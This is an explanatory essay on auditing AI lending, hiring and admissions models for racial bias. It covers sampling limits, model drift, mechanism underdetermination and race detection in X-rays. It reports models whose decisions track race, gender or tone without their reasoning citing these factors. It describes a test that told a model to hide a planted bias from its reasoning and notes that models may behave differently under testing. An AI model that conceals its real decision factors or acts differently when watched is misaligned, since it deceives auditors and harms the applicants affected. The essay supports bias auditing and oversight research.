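The auditor must still show that the model treated the name or dialect as a signal of race. An employer who sees the name Lakisha may discard the résumé because he concludes that the applicant is Black, or because he finds the name hard to spell. With a model, the auditor has to rule out similar alternatives. Dialect would be a poor candidate for a racial signal in OLMo, because the model's outputs gave no sign that it connected the dialect with race. A gap that appeared across many Black names, whether the model associated them with high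 or low status, would be much better evidence that it was responding to race.

On all of these views, the auditor can say that changing the names changed the bank's decisions, but the views differ on how she can describe the 3-point gap. On Sen and Wasow's view, she can call it the effect of one element of race. On Weinberger's, she can call it a response to a signal of race if she has evidence that status, familiarity and the other things a name conveys don't explain it. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's, she can say that the model acts on part of race as a social category, if distinctive names are part of it, but not that she has isolated race from other factors. On none of these views can she conclude from the name test alone that a particular Black applicant would have got the loan if that applicant had been white.

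If the gap had been zero, none of them would let her say that the model ignores race. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the model could have been acting on race through the features she held fixed, such as the postcode.

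## From the tested inputs to the rest of the model's behaviour

Even if the bank's auditor is confident that her names signal race, she has only seen how the model treats the applications she submitted, and the bank wants to know how it treats the rest. An application with thirty yes-or-no attributes has 2³⁰ possible profiles, or about 1.07 billion. Submitting each one once, at ten a second, would take more than three years. The auditor therefore has to generalise from a sample, and how far she can do so depends on how she drew it.

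### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose she draws 2,500 applications at random from those the bank received last year and submits each under a Black name and a white name. No decision flips, meaning that every applicant gets the same answer under both names. Let q be the share of all last year's applications that would flip. The probability of seeing no flips in the sample is

(1 − q)^2500

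If the flip rate q were 0.12 per cent, the chance of seeing no flips would be about 5 per cent, and it would be lower for any higher q. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the flip rate is below about 0.12 per cent. As a rule of thumb, n random pairs without a flip give an upper limit of about 3/n. With a language model, she would usually have to estimate how far the flip rate exceeds the noise floor, which takes more pairs.

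The limit doesn't depend on the number of possible profiles, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country. But if the bank handles a million applications a year, a limit of 0.12 per cent means that up to 1,200 of them could still flip. To lower the limit to 0.01 per cent, the auditor would need 30,000 pairs without a flip.

The limit also applies only to the population she sampled. Suppose the model penalises Black names only when the applicant is self-employed and has no credit history, and one in 2,000 of last year's applicants fits that description. The flip rate is then 0.05 per cent, and she has a 29 per cent chance of seeing no flips. If the bank starts advertising to delivery drivers and one applicant in twenty fits that description, the flip rate rises to 5 per cent, about forty times her limit, even though the model hasn't changed and her calculation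 was correct.

Rare groups are a problem even without such a shift. If a group makes up one in 1,000 applications, her sample will contain two or three of its members on average, and 8 per cent of such samples will contain none. The model could flip every decision in that group with an overall flip rate of only 0.1 per cent, which is within her limit. She should take a separate sample of any group she is worried about. Three hundred pairs from that group without a flip would put the group's flip rate below about 1 per cent.

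None of these limits would follow from 2,500 applications she wrote herself, because those are not a random sample of the bank's customers. A model may also behave differently during testing than in ordinary use.

### Average cases and worst cases

Research on auditing usually states its guarantees in terms of averages. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which is about auditing language models with few queries, looks for an estimate Δ̂ of the true disparity Δ such that

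P( |Δ̂ − Δ| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the error the auditor will tolerate, and δ is the risk she accepts of exceeding it. To measure a gap in approval rates to within 2.5 points with 95 per cent confidence, when the rates are near 50 per cent, she needs roughly 3,000 random applicants from each group. To halve the error, she needs four times as many.

Choosing the queries carefully can reduce this number, but only to a limited extent. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) considers an auditor who knows what kind of model she is testing. It measures the flexibility of that kind of model by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which such models can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the models are flexible enough and the auditor has too few queries, then for any method of choosing them, there is some population for which the estimate has more than a one-in-eight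 chance of being wrong by more than ε. Simple models are easier to audit because fewer of them fit the answers the auditor has already seen.

An average can be low even if many people are exposed to some version of the problem. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, define two measures that differ in this way. Expected risk is the share of inputs on which a model is wrong. Robust risk is the share for which at least one permitted alteration makes it wrong:

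E[ max over z in U(x) of 1( f(z) ≠ y ) ]

U(x) is the set of altered versions of the input x, y is the correct answer, and 1( ) equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For names, U(x) contains the same application under every name on a list, and the decision under the original name replaces y. Suppose the list has 50 names, and each flips the decision on a different 0.1 per cent of applications. A test that picks one name at random for each application will find a flip rate of 0.1 per cent, yet 5 per cent of applicants would get a different decision under at least one name.

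The strongest claim would be that no application flips at all. A proof in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) shows why this is hard to establish. It uses a set of models that each differ from a base model on just one query. Until the auditor makes that query, she gets the same answers from both models, even if she chooses each query based on earlier answers, so she must reach the same conclusion about both. If the bank's model flips only one of the billion profiles, and she has no clue which, she needs about half a billion queries for an even chance of finding it.

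She could rule out more with fewer queries by assuming that the model treats similar applications alike, but the outputs she has seen can't prove that assumption. A single flip that noise can't explain would disprove the claim, so it is worth looking for failures deliberately as well as sampling at random.

### An automated search for cues

A deliberate search usually covers only the cues someone thought to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of cues with a system that needs only a model's outputs. By "bias" they mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by something in the input, whether or not the shift is unfair. They looked for "unverbalized" biases, which are those that did not appear in a model's chain of thought as a reason for its decision.

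The search works as follows:

1. **Selecting examples.** The system sorts the applications into ten groups with similar text and takes three from each.
2. **Proposing concepts.** OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 applications, but not the tested model's answers, and lists concepts that might influence a biased person. For each concept, it writes one instruction for adding it to an application and another for removing it or replacing it with its opposite.
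3. **Editing.** A second model follows the instructions to make two versions of each application, such as a loan request in formal language and the same request in casual language.
4. **Checking the edits.** A third model rates up to 100 pairs per concept from 1 to 5 according to how well they change only that concept. The system drops the concept unless at least three-quarters of the pairs score 4 or 5.
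5. **Removing openly cited concepts.** The tested model decides on the unedited applications, and another model reads its reasoning. If more than 30 per cent of the answers cite the concept as a reason, the system drops it.
6. **Testing the rest.** The tested model decides on both versions of about 200 applications, and then on progressively more. At each stage, the system applies McNemar's test to the decisions that changed. It also reads the reasoning behind those decisions and drops the concept if more than 30 per cent of it cites the concept.

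Testing many concepts risks false alarms. If a search tested 100 concepts that had no effect, about five would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the threshold by the number of concepts (the Bonferroni correction). With 100 concepts, each needs a p-value below 0.0005, which corresponds to an effect of about 3.5 standard errors.

The system can stop testing a concept early if the evidence is strong enough. If the final threshold is z standard errors, the threshold after a fraction t of the applications is z/√t, so after a quarter of them an effect must reach about 7 standard errors. The system also abandons a concept when its chance of becoming significant falls below 1 per cent. Together, these rules reduced the number of queries by about a third.

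The search changes one concept at a time and averages over everything else in the applications, so it can cover 30 attributes with 30 tests instead of testing a billion profiles. However, a penalty that applies only to a particular combination of attributes can disappear in the average, and 30 attributes form 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three to check.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues had seven models decide whom to interview from 1,336 résumés, whether to approve 2,500 invented loan applications, and whether to admit 1,500 invented university applicants. They found 52 biases that the models did not mention. These biases changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4.

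| What raised acceptance | Task | Models | Size in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black name or identity | Hiring | Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Minority race or ethnicity | Loans | QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority race or ethnicity | Admissions | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |
| Being a woman | At least one of the three | All seven, including Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.5 to 6.0 |
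| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Correct English | Loans | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 |

In one invented loan application, Andre Thompson, a 55-year-old janitor, reported an income of $156,564 and asked for $115,486 to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. Neither quoted explanation mentioned his ethnicity. Few real janitors submit such an application, so the example also shows how much invented applicants can differ from a bank's customers.

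All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues count 22 gender effects and 21 race or ethnicity effects in the six models other than Grok, although one of the 21 concerns religion. The 43 effects are not independent, because the search often tested the same thing in several ways, such as changing a pronoun and changing a first name. Of the 18 combinations of model and task, 12 show a gender effect and 10 show a race or ethnicity effect.

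The direction matches what Gao and colleagues found in most of their newer models. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest the same explanation, overcorrection in training, but it is untested.

The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the 52 effects are too wide, because they were calculated with a method for comparing two separate samples, which doesn't account for each application appearing in both versions. A third of the intervals include zero, but that doesn't show that those effects are noise. For Claude's 6-point ethnicity effect on loans, the interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points, while the paired test gives much stronger evidence of an effect, with a p-value below one in a trillion.

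The sizes of the effects need more caution. Arcuschin and colleagues call them lower bounds because their strict thresholds exclude borderline cases. The thresholds are a good reason to think the search missed some biases, but they also make the reported biases look larger than they are. Suppose a true effect is 3 points and the standard error is 1 point. With a threshold of 3.5 standard errors, the search will report the effect only when it overestimates it.

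In a separate check on Gemma 3 12B, without the stopping rules, Arcuschin and colleagues generated three new sets of edits for each of nine hiring concepts. Signalling that an applicant was Black raised acceptance by 2.0 to 2.3 points. Adding a statement that the applicant was willing to relocate raised it by a similar amount, 2.2 to 3.1 points.

### Unexpected factors

The effects of Spanish, correct English and formal tone matter because a name test would have missed them. The search found no racial effect on loans for the two Gemma models, but it found that they favoured applicants who wrote formally. If members of one racial group write less formally on average, formality would act as a proxy for race.

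Arcuschin and colleagues checked whether the preference for Spanish speakers was a preference for languages in general. They added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés and tested four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German changed it by between −2.5 and +2.0 points. Mandarin raised acceptance by 5.5 points in one model and by 2.5 points or less in the others. The researchers think this pattern suggests an ethnic or cultural component.

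The evidence for that explanation is weak. None of the effects remained significant after correction, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, in which the search first found the preference. An employer in the United States might value Spanish more than French simply because more of its customers speak Spanish.

The effects did not always carry over to other tasks. Formal tone made no significant difference in hiring. Correct English raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points, but the search excluded this effect because the model gave correct English as a reason in 79 per cent of the answers checked. When Arcuschin and colleagues adapted an earlier study of GPT-3.5 in three languages, they found six significant biases in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian. An auditor who tests a bank's model on English applications therefore can't assume the result holds for Spanish ones.

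### What the reasoning text included

The list of 52 biases leaves out many things that influenced the models, because the search removes anything cited in their reasoning. Living near the job rather than in a distant country raised one model's acceptance rate by 20 points, more than three times the largest effect on the list. The search dropped this effect because the model's reasoning always cited location when its decision changed.

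This matters most for Grok 4.1 Fast, which mentioned race and gender far more often than the other models. In university admissions, Grok's reasoning cited one racial concept in 67.5 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. Grok wrote of one applicant that her likely minority status "adds diversity value". In loan decisions, it sometimes mentioned an applicant's background but called it irrelevant.

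The search reported no biases for Grok in admissions, but it had dropped 87 per cent of the concepts before testing them. Under the definition that Arcuschin and colleagues use, dismissing a concept as irrelevant also counts as citing it. If a model's reasoning dismissed an applicant's race as irrelevant, the search would therefore exclude any effect that race still had on the decision. An auditor looking for racial bias should measure the effect of every racial cue, whether or not the reasoning mentions race.

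In the one comparison available, training a model to reason at length didn't make it more open about its biases. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct started from the same base model, but only QwQ had this training. On the loan task, each had three unverbalized biases. The search removed 97.0 per cent of QwQ's significant concepts and 97.2 per cent of Qwen2.5's because the models' reasoning cited them.

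These figures depend on the model used to check whether the reasoning cites a concept. It agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 examples. When it was wrong, it more often marked a concept as cited when people thought it wasn't, so the search is more likely to miss an unverbalized bias than to report one wrongly.

### What the search can miss

To measure how many biases the search misses, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B hidden instructions to favour or penalise certain applicants. They used 20 concepts, each in both directions, and tested each of the resulting 40 biases twice, for 80 tests in total. In one test they told the model to keep the bias out of its reasoning, and in the other to state it openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases (85 per cent), with the right direction each time, and correctly removed all 40 open biases, for an overall accuracy of 92.5 per cent.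 It missed the other six secret biases because the model that read the reasoning wrongly classified them as stated there.

The search would probably find a smaller share of ordinary biases than of planted ones. The hidden instructions told the model always to approve one kind of applicant and always to reject the other, which should have a much larger effect than 2 to 6 points. The researchers calculated that a test with 1,600 pairs and a typical corrected threshold has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 4.6 points if a fifth of the decisions flip. Most of the effects they reported were smaller. They also chose the planted biases from concepts that the search had already proposed, so the test doesn't show how often the search fails to propose a concept that biases the model.

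That failure may be common for rare features. If a feature appears in one application in 100, there is a 74 per cent chance that a random set of 30 won't contain it. The search picks typical examples from each group, which may make unusual features even less likely to appear. Arcuschin and colleagues designed the system to let users add their own concepts, so a lender's auditor could add historically Black colleges, for example. It is less surprising than they suggest that the search rediscovered race and gender, because they instructed o3 to pay special attention to protected attributes.

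Repeating the search can also give different results. In five runs on Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, the search found a gender effect every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. No two runs found effects in opposite directions, but an auditor who ran the search once could easily have reported no racial effect.

The edits can also change more than they should. The check on their quality removed 42 per cent of the proposed concepts, and 65 per cent of those for hiring. One edit meant to change the prestige of an applicant's university also replaced a bachelor's degree with a two-year degree. Some edits that passed may have similar problems. To signal that an applicant was Black, the system sometimes added membership of a historically Black fraternity, which also gives the applicant an extra activity. A human rated 75 pairs and came within one point of the model's score on 80 per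 cent of them, but one point can separate a failing 3 from a passing 4.

Even when an edit changes only a name, it is unclear whether the model responded to race or to something else the name suggests. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the causal pathway would require more than outputs.

### When an audit expires

An audit describes the model as it was on the day of the test. If the bank runs its own model, the bank decides when to change it. If it rents a language model from a provider, it sends applications to a model by name, and the provider can change or replace the model under that name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, studied how this affects an audit over 13 months.

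Facchini asked models whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The pitch stayed the same within each comparison, but the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names covered both sexes and six groups, including white Americans, Latinx people and Han Chinese people. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and made 248,400 requests in total.

Of the four models in the first round, only a dated version of GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Facchini sent it identical prompts and compared nine effects of gender, origin and university. Together, these had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, and the 0.30 standard deviation advantage of French names over white American names disappeared.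 Five weeks later, the elite-university advantage was 0.38, almost the same as in September.

This is suggestive but limited evidence that the model's biases changed. None of the nine changes was individually significant once Facchini allowed for the small number of names and for multiple tests. The effect of Latinx names changed about as much in five weeks as it had in a year, so it may vary from run to run. The study included no Black names, so it can't show whether a gap between Black and white applicants would change. Facchini also couldn't tell from the outputs whether OpenAI had changed the software around the model or replaced the model.

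The problem is clearer with the other three models. Google and Mistral shut theirs down, and the company hosting DeepSeek-V3.1 withdrew it from the service Facchini had used. A customer would have had to switch to a model that the old audit didn't cover. DeepSeek's older model had funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among the founders who got money, the gap in the average amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who looked only at those amounts would have reported an improvement.

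A customer may not notice that a model has changed. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but the model's responses didn't show it. Providers promise between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model in the study, although they normally promise six. New York City, by contrast, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

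Ajarra and Basu propose a way to plan for such changes. The model's owner tells the auditor what kinds of model it might switch to, and the auditor uses a sample of the current model's decisions to identify replacements with the same gap in approval rates. They call this weak auditing if she finds one such replacement and strong auditing if she finds all of them. This could help a bank that builds its own models, but a bank that rents one can't tell the auditor what the provider will do next. Even a replacement with the same 20-point gap as the bank's old model could refuse different people, or respond to names that the old model ignored.

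Facchini recommends recording which version of a model answered each request and repeating the audit whenever the provider announces a change. The bank could also save the auditor's 1,000 pairs of applications and resubmit them every month, which might reveal a large unannounced change. But if about 90 decisions differ between the two names each time, as in the earlier example, random variation would usually hide a one-point change in the effect of a name.

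## Why identical outputs can come from different learned rules

Suppose the bank froze its model and the auditor could submit every possible application. She could then predict every decision the model would make, but she still might not know how it makes them, because two different calculations can give the same answer for every application.

### Two models that always agree

Suppose the bank's model receives three numbers about each applicant. The income score x₁ runs from 0 to 1. The postcode share x₂ is the proportion of people in the applicant's postcode who are Black. The name cue x₃ is 1 for a distinctively Black name and 0 for any other.

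Model A first estimates the applicant's race and then lowers the score in proportion to the estimate:

r = 0.5·x₂ + 0.5·x₃

score = x₁ − 0.4·r

Model B has no intermediate step:

score = x₁ − 0.2·x₂ − 0.2·x₃

An applicant has an income score of 0.7 and a distinctively Black name, and lives in a postcode where 80 per cent of residents are Black. Model A estimates r as 0.9 and returns 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34. Model B subtracts 0.16 for the postcode and 0.2 for the name, which also gives 0.34. Multiplying out Model A's formula gives Model B's, so the two models agree on every application, apart from tiny rounding differences, and no query can distinguish them.

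Both models therefore have the same gap between racial groups and respond in the same way to a changed name. It is less clear whether both have learned a representation of race. Model A has r, which differs on average between racial groups and affects the score. The amount that Model B subtracts for a postcode also does both, so under a loose definition Model B represents race too. A definition that distinguishes the models must require a single quantity that combines the cues, so that changing it changes the effect of all of them at once.

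Even then, the difference may depend only on the order of the arithmetic. If Model B added its two penalties before subtracting them, it would contain a quantity equal to 0.4·r.

Calling r an estimate of race is also an interpretation. If postcode and name predict both race and poverty among the bank's applicants, someone could relabel r "poverty" without changing the model. To choose between the labels, one would have to check whether r tracks race or poverty among applicants who don't fit the correlation between the two, such as wealthy Black applicants and poor white ones.

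### What the difference changes

As long as nobody alters the models, knowing which one the bank has would not improve the auditor's predictions. If the bank stops sending names, for example, both models raise this applicant's score to 0.54. Their outputs differ when someone changes a model's internals or trains it further.

Suppose the bank's engineers want to remove the penalty. In Model A they can set r to zero, which raises the applicant's score to 0.70. Model B has no r, so they have to find two separate weights. If they find and remove only the weight for names, the postcode penalty remains and the score is 0.54.

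Retraining can also affect the two models differently. Suppose the bank trains both models further on invented applicants who have distinctively Black names but live in postcodes with no Black residents. It uses x₁ as the correct score and keeps the weight on income fixed. Model B's postcode weight doesn't affect the error on these applicants, because x₂ is 0 for all of them. Training therefore removes the name penalty but leaves the postcode penalty unchanged.

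In Model A, the name penalty is the product of two numbers, c = 0.4 and the weight a = 0.5 that the name has in r. With very small steps, gradient descent, the usual training method, shrinks both numbers while keeping a² − c² constant at 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The penalty c × a approaches zero as c approaches 0 and a approaches 0.3. Because c also multiplies the postcode's part of r, the postcode penalty disappears too, even though the training examples included no one from a Black neighbourhood.

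| Change | Applicant's score from Model A | Applicant's score from Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| The bank stops sending names | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Engineers set r to zero | 0.70 | Not possible |
| The bank retrains on names only | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A model that estimates race won't always give this result. Suppose another version of Model A computes r at half the size, as 0.25·x₂ + 0.25·x₃, and multiplies it by c = 0.8. Its outputs are the same as before, but c starts out larger than a, so the same training reduces a to zero and leaves c at about 0.76. The postcode penalty only falls from 0.20 to 0.19 per unit of x₂. To predict what retraining will do, an engineer needs the actual weights, because knowing that the model estimates race may not be enough.

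### Bias in the outputs or in the mechanism

By many definitions, Models A and B are equally biased. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines biases as differences in performance for or against a subpopulation on a predictive task. This kind of definition suits the applicant, who loses the loan whichever model the bank uses. It also suits an auditor, who can apply it without seeing inside the model. But it groups together systems that need different repairs, and it doesn't show whether either model has learned anything about race.

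The alternative is to define bias by the process that leads to the output. The best-known argument that process can matter even when behaviour is identical is about intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which the machine's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line.

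Block's machine has a sensible reply to anything, but it only looks up replies that its programmers stored. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block therefore thinks it is about as intelligent as a toaster, and he concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He claims only that some processes, such as this kind of lookup, rule out intelligence. Other differences in process may not matter. If we met Martians who behaved as people do but had quite different psychological mechanisms, he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

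One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine, which by his own rough estimate would have to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a definition of intelligence has to hold for any logically possible machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to him, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is right, Block has not found a case in which behaviour stays the same and intelligence differs.

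A bank could easily build the equivalent machine. For a form with thirty yes-or-no questions, a table with one byte for each possible profile would take up about a gigabyte. Suppose the bank has a model like Model A for this form, copies all its decisions into such a table, and deletes the model. The table contains no estimate of race, and the bank finds each decision by looking it up, without any arithmetic.

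Most people would probably still call the table biased, because it refuses the same applicants as before. Bias seems to differ from intelligence here, since a stored refusal still denies someone a loan, while a stored pun is a poor reason to call a machine witty. Block could reply that the bias belongs to the deleted model and the table only reproduces it. He gives the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is intelligent. This may explain well where the table's bias came from, but it doesn't excuse the bank for using the table.

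Block's argument therefore supports the view that the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms. Showing that bias depends on the mechanism requires a separate argument, and the strongest one available is practical. Engineers need to know how a model works to repair it or predict how it will respond to training.

### Bias that a system does not represent

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Bias* (2020) that a system can be biased without containing any statement of the bias. She illustrates this with k-nearest neighbours, a simple learning method in which a program stores past cases with their correct labels. To classify a new case, the program finds the k stored cases most similar to it and assigns the most common label among them. In her example, the program is given the length and width of an unfamiliar object. The five stored objects closest to it in size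 are four snowboards and one ski, so the program classifies it as a snowboard.

Suppose a program uses people's ages to predict whether they are good with computers. If most of the older people in its records are bad with computers, it will tend to classify a new older person as bad with them too. The program uses only its stored cases and a way of measuring the distance between cases, so it has no rule about older people, either written by a programmer or learned from the records.

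Johnson describes several ways the records could have come to look like this. The programmer might have collected them at a library on the day high-school students were teaching residents of an assisted living facility to use social media. Or the person who labelled the cases might have been prejudiced. But the records might be accurate, because society has given older people fewer chances to learn. In that case, more careful data collection would not remove the pattern.

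The program in this example receives each person's age, so it has the category but lacks the stereotype. Johnson extends the argument to systems that lack the category too, because they can rely on proxies such as postcodes. Discouraging the use of proxies may make these systems less accurate, and she thinks the problem has no purely algorithmic solution.

Suppose a lender's program compares each applicant's postcode and name with those of past borrowers and refuses anyone whose five closest matches include three or more defaulters. With a suitable set of past borrowers, it could refuse the same applicants as a program that estimates each applicant's race and penalises Black people, even though it has no field for race and doesn't estimate it.

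In Johnson's wider theory, a bias is whatever takes a mind or program from certain inputs to certain conclusions in a way that mimics an inference from membership of a social group. For example, someone who learns that Mary is a woman might conclude that she is unsuited to a mathematics programme. Different people and computers might reach this conclusion by different processes, and all of them would be biased. Johnson (2024), in *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias*, defends this functional framework as a way to recognise both what social biases share and how they vary.

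On this account, Models A and B are both racially biased if their scores mimic an inference from race. This gives a reasonable answer to whether only Model A has learned race. Only Model A has learned to estimate race and use that estimate in its scores, but both models have learned to score people much as a lender would who knew their race and held it against them.

It is hard to decide what counts as mimicry. A model that marks down a postcode because the local factory closed may also lower the scores of a mostly Black group. If that counts as mimicry, nearly every lending model is racially biased. Johnson accepts a conclusion close to this, because she thinks bias exists wherever induction does and can be accurate or morally harmless. In *Varieties of Bias* (2024), she acknowledges that such wide use could make the concept too heterogeneous to study systematically. Anyone who uses "biased"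 as an accusation will need a narrower concept. The broader concept seems workable as a purely descriptive one, as long as people who use it argue separately that a particular bias is wrong.

### Knowing how a model learned and what it learned

The bank's engineers could follow every change to the model's weights during training and still be unable to say whether it uses a postcode as a sign of race or of a closed factory. The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes between not knowing how a neural network changes in response to data and not knowing what it has learned from the data. Progress on one problem does not necessarily bring progress on the other.

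By contrast, particle physicists learned what information a network needed without studying how its weights had changed. They had trained the network to recognise traces of a hypothetical particle in simulated data, and then reweighted the data to remove all information about the particle's mass. In one version of the problem, the network could no longer tell the particle from the background. In another, it still had some success until they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which the products of the collision flew apart.

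The bank could try something similar by retraining its model on data in which postcode carries no information about race. A large change in the refusals would suggest that the racial information had mattered. But the test would not distinguish Model A from Model B, which rely on the same information and differ only in how they combine it. Unlike the bank, the physicists had simulated their data themselves, so they knew which quantities the network might be using.

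### Whether simplicity can settle the question

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they don't treat them all as equally likely. An auditor could likewise argue that some mechanisms are simpler than others and therefore more probable. Bayes' rule shows how far this can take her:

P(A | outputs) / P(B | outputs) = [ P(outputs | A) / P(outputs | B) ] × [ P(A) / P(B) ]

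The left side is the odds that the bank has Model A rather than Model B, given the outputs. Both models predict the same outputs, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and the odds don't change however many applications the auditor submits. If she prefers one model, her reason has to come from the last ratio, which is how likely she thought Model A was relative to Model B before seeing any outputs.

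Model B is slightly simpler than Model A, because it uses two weights on the racial cues where Model A needs three numbers to do the same job. In a larger system, a model that estimates race could be the simpler one. Suppose a model receives forty racial cues and makes ten decisions about each applicant, such as the size of the loan and the interest rate. It would need 400 weights to have a separate one for every combination of cue and decision, but only 50 if it used a single estimate of race, with forty to compute the estimate and ten to apply it.

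Such an estimate would also produce a constant ratio between the effects of different inputs. If a name counts half as much as a postcode towards r, it will have half the postcode's effect on each of the ten decisions. With separate weights, the ratio could differ from one decision to the next, so a constant ratio would be evidence for a shared estimate. But the ratio could also come from the training data. If the loan officers who made the old decisions were reacting to each applicant's race, their records would contain the same ratios, and a model with 400 separate weights could learn each ratio separately.

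The model's errors could provide further evidence. In the earlier example of an applicant with three racial proxies, each proxy raises the probability that the applicant is Black, from 50 per cent to 80, then 94, then 98. A model that penalised people in proportion to this probability would add a large penalty for the first proxy and very little for the third. Model B instead takes off 0.2 for a Black name whatever the postcode. A model that estimated race would also penalise white people it misclassified as Black, and the same people would do worse in all ten decisions.

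An auditor can test for these patterns with queries. Suppose 80 per cent of models that estimate race react less and less to each further cue, and 20 per cent of models that don't estimate race do the same. If she initially thought a model was equally likely to estimate race or not, finding this pattern would raise the probability that it does to 80 per cent. But those two percentages can come only from models whose internals researchers have examined. A model that doesn't estimate race could also reproduce the pattern exactly by using separate weights for combinations of cues, and more queries would not distinguish it from one that does.

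Block considers a similar way to save a behavioural definition of intelligence, which is to require that a system give sensible answers without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This would exclude his machine, but he replies that it concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. It also doesn't exclude other strange mechanisms, such as a computer that predicts a philosopher's every remark by calculating the paths of all the particles in her body. Block doubts that this computer would be doing philosophy.

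A very simple program can seem sophisticated, so an auditor should be cautious about inferring complex rules from a model's outputs. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist had about two hundred lines of code. It looked for words such as "father" and returned stock questions about them. Even so, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. If a bank's model responds to several racial cues, an auditor should likewise consider whether a few separate rules could explain the responses.

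### Race in medical images

The bank's auditor knows to examine names and postcodes, but with medical images people may not know what the cue is. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists generally consider almost impossible. The three main collections held chest X-rays from more than 200,000 patients.

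The measure of success is the AUC, or area under the curve. For Black patients, this is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher "Black" score than a randomly chosen patient who is not Black. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares the results for networks given images with those for models given only other facts about the patients.

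| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the collection it was trained on | 0.98 to 0.99 (Black patients) |
| Chest X-rays from a different collection | 0.96 to 0.98 (Black patients) |
| Chest CT scans | 0.87 to 0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

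The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were using. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone appears, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. In most cases, the result barely changed when the networks were given only a ninth of the image. Networks also did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists in the team could not tell they were X-rays. Blurring reduced the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, but networks still did better than chance at a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature, region or level of detail that accounted for the predictions.

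This is the second kind of ignorance in Boge's distinction, and it has lasted despite many tests. The tests rule out simple explanations based on weight or diagnosis, but they are less conclusive about diseases that affect the image in ways the diagnoses don't record. When the researchers trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC fell to 0.75. That could mean that disease patterns had contributed to the earlier results, or that balancing the data had left fewer images for training.

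Another possibility is that the networks recognised differences in how hospitals take the images, which medical models are known to do. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, describes COVID-19 models that had learned which institution an image came from instead of the features of the disease. Other models predicted pneumonia by learning where the X-ray had been taken.

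Gichoya and colleagues have some good evidence against this explanation. Their networks still recognised race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. The networks did worse on digitised copies of X-rays, but still better than chance. They also note that two of their image collections came from places that imaged all patients in the same locations by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". That assumption needs checking, because staff in one hospital can still use different exposures or positions for different patients.

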